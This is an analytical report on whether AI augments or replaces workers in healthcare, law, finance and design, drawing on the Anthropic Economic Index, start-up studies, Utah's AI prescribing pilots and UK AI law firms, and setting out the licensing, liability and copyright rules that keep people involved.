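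Lawyers also have a market to protect. In England and Wales, only authorised people may carry out certain kinds of legal work, known as reserved legal activities. When the British government proposed lifting "unnecessary legal barriers" to AI in legal services, the Law Society asked it to keep the current regulation, including for reserved activities. Local Government Lawyer's *Lawyers need more guidance on use of AI, Law Society tells Government* reports that the Society also asked for guidance on whether lawyers must always oversee AI. The rules on this point are apparently less settled than the profession's public statements suggest.

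The AMA, the Montefiore nurses and the bar association each want someone from their own profession to make the final decision. The AMA wants a doctor to review an insurer's refusal. Shuler wanted a licensed nurse to do the last check before a case goes to the insurer. They may all be right, since each profession knows best what can go wrong in its own work. But a promise that AI will only assist the person who decides does little to protect the jobs of the people who prepare the decision. A court could follow the American guidelines, with judges reading and deciding every case, and still need fewer clerks to do research.

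The bar association's report does raise concerns about junior staff, but mainly about their skills. Law360's *ABA Flags AI Fears* (2025) lists the erosion of junior associates' skills among the top concerns in the report.

### Finance and design

Financial firms have reason to describe AI differently to different audiences. In 2024, British firms told their regulators that only 2% of their AI uses were fully autonomous. A firm reporting to its regulator would want to show that people are in control. Morgan Stanley says its meeting software drafts notes for an adviser to edit, a description that would also appeal to clients who pay for personal advice.

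Investors are more interested in costs. An executive who tells them that AI only makes existing staff's work more pleasant gives them little reason to expect higher profits, so executives have an incentive to talk about hours saved or jobs the firm no longer needs. This can make a bank sound more committed to replacing staff than it is, just as its answers to a regulator can make it sound less committed. The bank may not carry out the planned cuts it announces to investors.

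The evidence for calling AI an assistant in design is weak. Popa and colleagues describe AI in design and sales as "a force multiplier for human creativity". They infer this from job advertisements that mention communication, routine and leadership skills in fairly balanced proportions. An advertisement for a designer could have had the same mix before generative AI existed.

Job advertisements are especially likely to miss replacement in design, because clients buy some of this work from freelancers. A café owner who generates a logo with AI instead of commissioning one doesn't post a job advertisement. An employer recruiting a staff designer also has a reason not to mention replacement, since an advertisement that makes the job sound temporary may put off good candidates.

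### What AI start-ups are trying to sell

AI companies' descriptions of their products show which jobs they have in mind. In *Follow the money*, Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues (2026) studied 958 AI start-ups that the American investor Y Combinator had funded up to March 2024. They paired each start-up with each of 1,016 occupations. For each pair, they gave Meta's language model Llama 3 a description of the start-up and a short summary of the occupation, and asked for a yes or no answer on whether the product could "help directly replace humans" in some of the job's tasks. Each occupation's score is based on its number of yes answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

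General office clerks scored highest. Lawyers scored about 0.05 and database administrators about 0.8, although an older index based on the abilities each job requires gives the two almost the same score. Judges and paediatric surgeons also scored low. The researchers suggest that start-ups avoid jobs where mistakes have very serious consequences or where people object on ethical grounds to a machine making the decision.

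They also averaged the scores by sector, giving more weight to occupations that employ more people. Finance and professional services were among the most targeted sectors. Health care was in the middle, as were arts and entertainment. Lawyers have a very low score despite the high average for professional services. Most health care occupations have low start-up scores but vary in theoretical exposure, and the researchers expect AI to complement many of them.

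These results broadly agree with those from the job advertisements, where finance was also closer to automation than healthcare and law. The agreement adds some support because the start-up study doesn't depend on how employers write about jobs. But the study counts start-ups regardless of how many customers they have, so a legal product that every large law firm buys would add no more to the lawyers' score than one that nobody buys. The data also stop in March 2024.

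The explanation for the lawyers' low score is not entirely convincing either. Fenoaltea and colleagues cite the difficulty of automating the judicial system, which applies well to judges but much less to a lawyer drafting a lease. The job summaries they used cover only essential tasks, so routine work that a start-up might target could be missing. However, they repeated the analysis with more detailed lists of work activities and report consistent results.

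Vendors' vocabulary can be misleading. Nowadays, one of the start-ups in the study, sells what the researchers describe as an event-planning "copilot". The word suggests that a person remains in charge, but the product contacts venues, negotiates with them and handles the administration. It makes sense for a vendor to combine a reassuring name with an ambitious list of functions, because the staff who will use the product want to hear that it helps them, while the manager who pays for it wants to know how much paid work it will replace.

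Researchers also choose how to describe AI. An earlier version of the start-up study, *Follow the money* (2024), said that the index counts products that can "substitute" for essential tasks and that it reflects interest in "partially or fully automating a job". The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026 says only that the products match the descriptions of occupations, and it describes the index as neutral on whether AI complements or substitutes for people. But in that version, the researchers still asked Llama 3 whether the product can directly replace humans.

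## Do workers use AI as a helper or hand whole tasks to it?

Usage records show what people do with AI rather than how they present it in job advertisements and union statements. The most detailed public records come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in February 2025 and draws on large samples of conversations with Claude. A Claude model matches each conversation to a task in the O*NET database and classifies how the user and the AI divided the work.

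Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, describe five types of conversation, two of which count as automation:

| Type | What the user does | Counts as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive | Hands over a task, with minimal back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on a task together with Claude | Augmentation |
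| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for comments on their own work | Augmentation |

"Translate this document" is a directive request. Asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual is a feedback loop. A lawyer who writes half a clause, has Claude suggest the rest and then reworks both halves is iterating, and one who asks Claude to find weaknesses in a finished contract is validating. Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to tell apart, since both can go on for many rounds. The 66% of users who told the Census Bureau that they only augment tasks had to make this distinction themselves.

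Fewer than half of the chat conversations are about work. In February 2026, 42% were personal and another 12% were coursework (Anthropic, 2026). A student who asks Claude to explain photosynthesis adds to the augmentation share, so the figures describe Claude's users in general, not just people at their jobs.

### Chat since January 2025

A series from Anthropic (2026) shows how the split changed during 2025. The percentages don't add up to 100 because some conversations fit neither category.

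| Chat sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Anthropic originally gave the first split as 57% to 43% (Axios, *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025). Those figures may have left out the conversations that fit neither category.

In August 2025, automation overtook augmentation for the first time, which looked like a turning point. Appel and colleagues suggested that better models may need fewer corrections, or that users may have learned to trust Claude with whole tasks. They thought that if models can do more, the people who used to do those tasks are at greater risk of displacement, but if users are learning a skill, the workers who learn it fastest could see higher demand and better pay.

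Three months later, augmentation was ahead again. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It still saw a trend towards automation, because automation's share was four points higher in November than in January. But Appel and colleagues had also classified the August conversations with an older Claude model, which put automation at 45% instead of 49%. The choice of classifier can therefore change the result by as much as the change from January to November. By February 2026, augmentation was at 53%, according to PPC Land. Together, these figures seem to show a roughly even split with no clear trend.

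Experience with Claude doesn't seem to make people delegate more, either. In February 2026, users who had signed up at least six months earlier made fewer directive requests and iterated more than newer users, contrary to what Anthropic had suspected. Their conversations also succeeded about three to four percentage points more often, as judged by Claude, even when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task. Some of this could be survivorship bias, because people who got poor results may have left before reaching six months.

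### Business use through the programming interface

Companies can also connect their own software to Claude through a programming interface, or API. A retailer might automatically send Claude every customer complaint and receive a draft reply to each. Automation is more common here than in chat because no person is refining each request. In August 2025, Appel and colleagues found automated patterns in 77% of business use through the API, compared with about half of chat.

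The 77% figure is out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that automation had "decreased sharply" in its API data. By then, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made up a large share of the API sample. It breaks a job into many small calls to the model, which the Index labels as distinct tasks, so the decrease doesn't necessarily mean that companies were putting people back in charge. PPC Land attributes the decrease to a shift in how workflows are classified. Anthropic still described API work as far more likely than chat to be directive.

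Neither data source shows what happens outside the exchange with Claude. If a hospital's software sends Claude a transcript of each appointment and gets back a draft note, which the doctor spends five minutes correcting, the API record shows a directive request, but the doctor is still doing the task with help. Chat records can miss replacement. A client who writes a blog post with Claude instead of hiring a freelancer counts as augmented. This may be fairly common, since 27% of respondents to Anthropic's 2026 survey of its users said that AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy.

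### How 78.7% becomes 46.2%

Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, used the Index's data on 3,364 tasks and found that 78.7% of interactions were augmentation. They concluded that AI mostly enhances human work and that this challenges the idea of AI as a "job killer". But they counted only directive conversations, 21.3% of the total, as automation. Feedback loops made up another 32.5%, and Jadhav and Danve counted these as augmentation. Under Anthropic's rule, the same data give:

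- automation: 21.3% + 32.5% = 53.8%
- augmentation: 78.7% − 32.5% = 46.2%

Moving one category turns a large majority for augmentation into a small majority for automation. There is some case for Jadhav and Danve's choice, since a person who keeps sending work back is at least supervising it. However, they write that Anthropic's analysis found augmentation ahead by roughly four to one, when Anthropic's original split was 57% to 43%, or about 1.3 to one.

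The corrected 46.2% still isn't directly comparable with the chat shares in the table above. In that series, feedback loops account for only 10% to 14% (all automation minus directive conversations), less than half of the 32.5% here. Jadhav and Danve don't say whether they gave more weight to tasks that appear in more conversations. If they didn't, a rare task counts as much as correcting software errors, which alone made up 6% of chat in November 2025, and the same records could produce a very different average.

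### Health, legal, financial and design tasks

The Index groups tasks by the occupations that normally do them. Appel and colleagues found that directive use rose across a wide range of these groups, and Anthropic described the later shift back towards augmentation as equally broad, so no single profession seems to have driven either change.

These groups don't match professions well, because the classifier identifies the task and not the person asking. Anthropic found that medical questions and investment advice make up more of Claude's use at weekends, when patients and private investors have time to ask. The classifier could count these conversations as the work of doctors or financial advisers. Even a precise split between automation and augmentation for "health tasks" would mix clinicians with people asking about their own symptoms.

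Design is grouped with the arts, entertainment, sports and media, and this group's growth in late 2025 came mainly from copyediting and writing fiction. More than 80% of conversations that produce creative writing are personal, and much of that writing is fan fiction, poetry and invented worlds. The group made up 10.2% of chat in the first sample, compared with 5.9% for business and financial operations, but its share is weak evidence of how many designers were using Claude. Neither healthcare nor law was among the eight largest groups, the smallest of which had 4.5%.

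In finance, people use Claude both as a helper and to carry out whole tasks. They use chat to prepare investment memos, while automated trading and market operations at least doubled their share of API use between November 2025 and February 2026. In those automated workflows, Claude monitors positions, proposes specific investments and informs traders about the market, though a trader may still approve each proposal.

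In healthcare, the Index shows the most activity in clerical work. In the data that Jadhav and Danve used, medical records specialists scored 0.667 for observed exposure on a scale from 0 to 1, the fourth-highest score of 756 occupations. A hospital could therefore use AI heavily without a doctor or nurse delegating any care to it.

The evidence for law is indirect. In work conversations with Claude, users take 1.53 times as many turns on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as on tasks from the worst-paid third, and Claude writes 1.34 times as much per turn. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of augmentation, since people stay involved when Claude does more. Lawyers are well paid, so their tasks may follow the same pattern. But pay is only loosely linked to the amount of text Claude processes. For example, pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet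 conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as much text.

### The same output with less supervision

Anthropic also measures how much autonomy users give Claude, using a classifier that rates each conversation from 1 (no autonomy) to 5 (extreme autonomy). For the June 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic compared Claude Code with a combined sample of ordinary chat and Cowork, its product for longer office tasks.

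Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat for 26 of 31 types of output. The gap averaged 0.37 points. About two-thirds of it came from people delegating more when they wanted the same thing, and the rest came from people asking for different things. Requests for blog posts, for example, were similar in both places, but the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

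Claude Code users also choose the most capable models more often, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. Among conversations with the mid-range model, Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. The product people use seems to affect how much they delegate, perhaps because they tend to reply to each answer in a chat window but can leave Claude Code to work unattended for an hour. People who already wanted to delegate may also be more likely to choose Claude Code. If law firms and design studios move from chat to such tools, their use of AI could become more automated even if the models stay the same.

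Handing a whole task to AI (automation) doesn't always mean letting it make many decisions (autonomy). Anthropic's example of directive use, a form of automation, is a translation request. Yet translations are among the outputs with the least autonomy, because the original text largely determines the answer. Websites and presentations are among those with the most, because users leave Claude to choose between many possible versions. Those choices are a large part of what a designer is paid for.

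### Heavy delegators are more optimistic

From April 2026, Anthropic also surveyed Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their usage. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person between mid-May and early June and left out anyone with fewer than five sessions. For each person it calculated an automation share, the proportion of their sessions that were either directive or feedback loops.

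People with a higher automation share were more likely to expect AI to improve their working lives over the next year. This held for all six aspects in the survey: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and human contact. The link was strongest for pay and finding a new job. They were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable, and they reported learning as much from it as other users did. Anthropic acknowledges that people can lose skills without noticing, so these answers don't rule out deskilling.

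AI enthusiasts may both delegate more and expect better outcomes. To account for this, Anthropic controlled for how long each person had used Claude, assuming that early adopters are more enthusiastic, and the results barely changed. This is a weak test because Anthropic's February data showed that longer-standing users delegate less. Either enthusiasm doesn't increase delegation in the way this explanation requires, or length of use doesn't measure enthusiasm.

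The sample also differs greatly from the general workforce. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for only 4% of US jobs, and 23% were managers, compared with 7% of the workforce. Only 12% were women, whose automation shares were 7.3 percentage points lower than men's even after Anthropic accounted for occupation. The results may not hold for nurses, most of whom are women and few of whom spend the day at a computer.

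Respondents were more pessimistic about junior colleagues' jobs than about their own. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while more than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60%. A manager who hands a junior's tasks to Claude has good reason to expect to keep their own job while the junior loses theirs.

Early-career workers said AI could already do a larger share of their work than experienced workers said it could. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year. The tasks respondents most often said AI would never manage were those that need judgment and knowledge of the situation. The most experienced were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people.

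### Which tasks workers want to keep

Anthropic asked people what an economy shaped by AI should look like in ten years. Over half of respondents hoped to collaborate with AI on meaningful work, and just over half hoped it would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. These hopes are compatible only if AI takes over the tedious tasks but not the meaningful ones.

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is automating the work people enjoy. They asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well on questions such as whether the task called for new ideas, made them happy or left them free to decide how to do it. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to simulate workers' answers for 10,131 tasks, and compared tasks with high and low exposure to AI according to an index built from patents.

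Tasks exposed to AI scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, qualities that also scored high in sectors such as the arts, engineering, computing and science. Less exposed tasks depended more on emotional awareness, personal contact and relationships, and clustered in healthcare, education, social services and sales. This contradicts the usual expectation that AI will do the tedious work and leave people with the interesting work.

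The finding about creativity is less secure than the others. When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the analysis with human ratings alone, six of the seven differences between exposed and less exposed tasks remained. The one that disappeared, and the one that matters most for design, was whether a task requires new ideas or creativity. The human sample was much smaller, so it could have missed a real difference. But GPT-4o's ratings may also reflect stereotypes about which jobs are creative. For example, it rated preparing survey data for analysis as routine, while a person who knew the task said it involved creativity and moral judgment.

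The researchers' main check on GPT-4o's ratings is only moderately reassuring. Adding them to the workers' own ratings raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.634 to 0.742, a gain of 0.108, but adding them in random order still raised it by 0.079. Most of the gain therefore came from having another steady rater, and a smaller part from GPT-4o understanding the tasks.

People who enjoy a task may also want AI to help with it. An illustrator who loves drawing, for example, may still want software to fill in the backgrounds. Stanford's 2025 survey by Shao and colleagues asked workers more directly about the role they want AI to have, using a scale of human agency that runs from AI driving a task, through equal partnership, to a person driving it. According to Ranjit and colleagues' summary of the results, workers were comfortable with AI handling information-centred tasks and preferred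 to concentrate on interpersonal and organisational work.

This suggests a sharper conflict in design than in law or finance. AI can choose a layout or develop a first idea, but many designers entered the profession to do that work themselves. Lawyers and financial analysts spend much of their time on tasks such as reviewing documents or compiling figures, and could hand over a good deal of this work while continuing to work with their clients. This contrast is an inference from the kinds of task involved, and it won't fit everyone. Some lawyers take great pride in their drafting, and many designers would gladly hand over routine tasks such as resizing banners.

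The work left after delegation also depends on the job. Anthropic considered what each occupation would look like without the tasks people already bring to Claude. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep ticket purchases and payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. National Nurses United fears that nurses, like the travel agents in this example, will lose the more complex parts of their work.

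Ranjit and colleagues also asked 197 AI developers how they would design a system to help with the same tasks. The developers emphasised politeness, strictness and imagination. The workers wanted a straightforward, tolerant and practical system, and often described the developers' choices as sources of delay or rigidity.

Employees don't always get to choose how much to delegate. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, distinguishes between automation imposed by management and experiments started by staff. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI, and they described few layoffs but less hiring. For example, a designer might keep all the tasks they enjoy while the company decides not to hire another designer.

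## Where must a person remain responsible for the work?

The law also limits how much work an employer can hand to AI. In some jobs only a licensed person may do the work, and in others someone must answer for it even if they did little of it. OpenAI uses the term "human necessity" for a legal, relational or physical reason to keep a person in a job. The legal reasons are much stronger in medicine and law than in finance, and they barely exist in design.

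### Who may do the work

American state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. Utah has begun to make exceptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and an industry's regulator can agree to set aside a state rule for one company and one product. The exception lasts up to 12 months at first and can be extended at most twice, by a year each time, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

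The first of these agreements to cover prescriptions was with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports a price of $4 per renewal. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

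The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases for reducing doctors' review of prescription renewals. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it. In the third, doctors review only a random sample. In July 2026, Doctronic was still in the first phase and expected to move soon to fully automated refills.

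Utah has since tightened the rule for leaving the first phase. Each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, whereas the pilot could originally advance after 250 in total. Some of the approved lists in Utah's refill pilots include about 200 drugs, so under the original rule, renewals of a drug could have been automated before a doctor had reviewed any of them.

A second company, Nolla Health, has permission to go further and issue new prescriptions, though only for acne and only for creams and gels. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives a starting price of $4.99 a month. The software chooses from treatments approved in advance, and has to block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or severely affected. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot runs until 5 October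 2027. Its account of the doctors' role differs from the state's own:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A doctor approves each prescription in advance, for 100 patients | Two independent doctors approve each prescription in advance |
| 2 | Doctors review prescriptions daily after issue, for 500 patients | Doctors review prescriptions weekly after issue |
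| 3 | Doctors review a sample weekly | Auditors check at least 10% monthly |

The state may be describing its standard for this kind of pilot rather than Nolla's particular terms. In both versions, doctors approve prescriptions in advance only during the first stage.

Utah can waive state rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor who spoke to ASCO AI in Oncology, asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether federal law lets anyone but a human prescribe. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to act against the refill programme, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). AI prescribing in Utah therefore depends partly on the FDA not intervening, which could change.

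In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) in England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The SRA did not waive any of its requirements. After a customer uploads an unpaid invoice, Garfield checks whether the claim is still in time and whether the debtor is solvent, then drafts a reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor still doesn't pay, it can prepare the claim, the bundle of documents for trial and the written argument.

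The SRA's description of Garfield as the first purely AI-based firm it has authorised is a little misleading, because the firm opened with about 15 staff, including four solicitors and a barrister, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The client must approve every step, and the system may not propose case law, which language models are prone to invent. The software works under a licence held by a firm with lawyers in it. In June 2026 Garfield won a trial against a solicitor and a barrister, according to Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026).

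Other firms have followed. Lawfairy, which describes itself as technology-only, completed its first case for a consumer in November 2026, obtaining a UK visa for a Swiss national (Rose, 2026, *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*). Conclusive Legal, which sells fixed-price litigation and calls itself AI-powered but "human first", launched the same month (Legal Futures, 2026, *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval*).

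Much legal help in England needs no licence, because the restrictions cover only reserved activities such as conducting litigation. In December 2026, the government highlighted four companies that use AI to improve access to justice, and three of them were unregulated (Rose, 2026, *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*). American states generally define the practice of law more broadly, so a company that sells individual legal advice there without a lawyer runs a greater risk of breaking the law.

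Financial regulators mostly license firms. An American company whose software recommends investments can register as an investment adviser, like any other advisory firm, and doesn't need a person to approve each recommendation. Graphic design requires no licence, so anyone may draw a logo or have a machine draw one.

### Who answers for mistakes

Utah relaxed its licensing rules for these pilots but kept its liability rules. Every prescription goes out under the name and licence of a human doctor, the "prescriber of record". The company must carry malpractice cover that includes AI or set aside its own funds, and injured patients can still sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires Doctronic to protect the state agencies involved against any claims.

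In the later phases, prescriptions will carry a doctor's name even though no doctor read them before they reached the pharmacy. The state says the doctor approves them through the protocol that physicians set for the software. That makes somebody accountable, but not in the same way as a doctor who has looked at the patient's case. It is uncertain how a court would divide the blame between the doctor and the company.

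Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has required health insurers to have a doctor or another qualified clinician make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Software may help prepare the decision. The rule applies only to decisions that go against the patient, so insurers can still automate approvals.

A lawyer's duty to check AI output has several sources. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. In federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry.

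*Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, became the standard warning about unchecked AI use in legal work. One lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the resulting brief without reading the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Court rules made the signing lawyer responsible for the brief, but that did not ensure he checked it. The penalty came afterwards, and it mainly serves to deter other lawyers from filing unchecked work.

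Fear has not been enough to prevent the misuse of AI in law. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. In August 2026 the SRA published a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), after missteps at firms including Pinsent Masons and Sullivan & Cromwell (Cox, 2026, *‘Shocked it has taken them so long’*). These are large firms with plenty of staff to check citations. According to O’Boyle’s (2026) summary, the notice requires solicitors to verify what they submit to courts, supervise work for clients and stay accountable for anything they produce with AI.

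In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to have each model tested by people who did not build it and who have enough authority to object. Under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the main specific reasons, even if its software is too complicated to explain.

Neither of these rules requires a person to decide each application. A bank can refuse applicants automatically if it has tested the model properly and can tell each applicant why. The rules preserve jobs for model validators and compliance staff, not loan officers. This may be one reason people in finance are more comfortable with the word "automation" than people in medicine.

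Designers answer mainly to their clients. If a designer delivers an image that infringes someone's rights, the client may have a claim under the contract, but no regulator can bar the designer from practising. A client who generates the image without a designer bears the risk of infringement alone, and many would accept that for a poster.

### Who owns the result

Copyright is the nearest thing designers have to a legal reason for keeping a person involved. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that American copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026.

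Most commercial images have some human contribution, so the harder question is how much is enough for copyright. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office took the view that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control over the result to make them its author. A person can own the parts they created, such as their own drawing that remains visible in the output, their changes to the output, or a creative arrangement of generated pictures. The office had applied similar reasoning in 2023 to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with images generated by Midjourney, when it protected the text and the arrangement but not the individual images.

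Copyright law gives designers weaker protection than a licence gives doctors. A licensing law forbids unqualified people to do the work. Copyright law lets anyone generate an image and use it commercially, though they can't stop others from copying the parts that no human made. That hardly matters for a banner that will be online for a week. A café's logo may not need copyright either, since trademark rights come from using a sign in business and don't depend on who drew it.

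Someone who isn't a professional designer, such as a marketing manager, may contribute enough to own the result by rearranging and repainting generated pictures. Copyright gives clients good reason to pay for human work only when exclusive ownership is a large part of what they are buying, as with a film character or a game that others would like to imitate. It is mostly irrelevant in healthcare, law and lending, since a patient, for example, wants the right prescription and doesn't need to stop others from copying it.

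### Whether checking is worth the trouble

Even where no rule requires a person, an employer may need one to catch errors. Whether it does depends on how serious an error would be, how soon it would be noticed, and whether checking the work is cheaper than having a person do it.

The last of these is easy to put as a formula. Let D be the time a task takes by hand, C the time it takes to check the AI's version, and p the share of versions that fail the check and have to be redone. Using AI saves time if

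C + pD < D

Suppose a lawyer needs 30 minutes to find and read a case that supports an argument. Reading a case that the AI has found takes 15 minutes, but one in ten is useless and the lawyer then has to do the 30-minute search anyway. The average is 15 + 3 = 18 minutes, a saving of 12. A lawyer who checks only that the case exists might spend one minute instead of 15 and save 26. That would catch an invented case but not a real one that fails to support the argument. The quicker check is obviously tempting, but an opponent or a judge may discover an error it misses within weeks.

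A bad prescription renewal can go unnoticed for much longer. Lisinopril lowers blood pressure, and high blood pressure often has no symptoms, so a patient on the wrong dose may feel well. Drug Topics (2026) reports the objection that Doctronic's system can't measure the blood pressure of someone who asks for lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can. The check is easy, but it requires someone in the room with the patient, or at least a reliable reading from home.

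Utah's thresholds also provide less assurance than they appear to. If doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2% (roughly 3 divided by 250, at 95% confidence). Sampling 10% of prescriptions afterwards is a good way to estimate how often the software goes wrong, but nine out of ten errors will fall outside the sample. Reviewing every prescription in advance protects each patient, whereas reviewing a sample afterwards protects future patients, provided that somebody acts on the results.

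A bank eventually learns which of its borrowers default, but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. To check a refusal properly, a loan officer would have to reassess the whole application, which would use up most of the time the model had saved. Testing the model on many cases at once takes less work, and the 2011 guidance encouraged banks to do this.

A client can tell within seconds whether they like a logo, and replacing a bad one costs little until it is on the shopfront. They are likely to miss a resemblance to another company's trademark, and checking for that takes a search and perhaps a lawyer. A designer's judgment may still produce a much better logo, but the client doesn't need a designer to judge whether the result is acceptable. This weakens the designer's position more than the absence of a licence does.

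### Protecting patients or protecting doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the service had launched. In April, 11 of its 14 members wrote to the state asking it to suspend the pilot. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

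The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. It added that the chatbot asks about side effects, interactions and allergies each time. Whether this is better or worse than ordinary practice depends on how carefully doctors review refills now, and neither letter includes evidence about that. If a busy doctor approves a renewal in a few seconds, the chatbot has a lower standard to beat than the one the board describes.

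People who want looser rules reply that licensing also protects those who already have a licence. They argue that reserving prescriptions and lawsuits for professionals keeps prices up, so some people go without. Garfield's co-founder got the idea from his brother-in-law, a plumber who usually wrote off unpaid bills without hiring a lawyer, because pursuing them cost too much. Paul Philip, then the SRA's chief executive, said of such innovations that "we cannot afford to pull up the drawbridge". The Utah Department of Commerce makes a similar case, noting that most of the state's counties are officially short of mental health providers.

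The companies have their own financial interest, and the doctors' worries had some basis. Since the agreement, Utah has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. That suggests the first list needed more scrutiny from doctors than it got. The state now takes new proposals to a working group of the medical board.

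The early results are inconclusive. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, about three months in, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits. But doctors were approving every renewal at the time, so we can infer little about the safety of the software alone. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure whether patients did well.

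The argument that these rules protect professionals' work is strongest where a rule requires a professional's involvement without evidence that the professional catches mistakes. It applies least to narrow rules such as the ban on Garfield proposing case law, which addresses a known fault and creates no work for anyone. Staged review can show whether requiring a doctor's approval catches mistakes. If doctors rarely correct the software in ways that help patients, the case for having them approve every renewal is much weaker.

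### One signature, many prescriptions

A rule that somebody must sign preserves a role, but it doesn't fix how many people an employer needs to fill it. Suppose a doctor takes three minutes to review a prescription renewal. Reviewing 10,000 renewals takes 500 hours, while reviewing a 10% sample takes 50. The prescriptions still carry a doctor's name, but the same doctor can now answer for ten times as many in the same time. Referrals and complaints would take up some of the time saved. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, expects handing over routine tasks to let doctors manage thousands more patients.

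A person can sign off on a decision with very little work, even when the rules require each case to be decided individually. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, after software had flagged them. At that speed, the rejections would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Cigna disputed the report. California law now requires a clinician to make such decisions and to consider the patient's own circumstances, but it sets no minimum time.

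At Garfield, too, co-founder Philip Young began by checking every document the system generated, and planned to check only a sample once he was confident in it. Legal Futures also quotes him as saying that law firms using Garfield saw they could take on more small debt claims without hiring more staff.

To protect the number of jobs, a rule would have to set a ratio of workers to work. California has set one for hospital nurses since 2004, allowing each intensive care nurse no more than two patients. Utah's published answers about its pilots include no such limit on how many prescriptions one doctor may be responsible for. The pilots do require patients to see a clinician, in person or by video, after a certain number of refills, which will preserve some appointments.

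## When does faster work lead to fewer workers?

Even where the law requires a person, an employer may need fewer people once AI speeds up the work. The number needed depends largely on whether the work gets cheaper and how much more of it customers then buy. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, models this with a textile industry. In his model, competition keeps the price of cloth equal to the cost of the labour in it, so when a yard takes less labour, its price falls and customers buy more. Employment rises if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

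Let h be the hours of labour per unit of work before AI, and h′ the hours afterwards. If the price falls in the same proportion as the hours, the demand for labour changes by the factor

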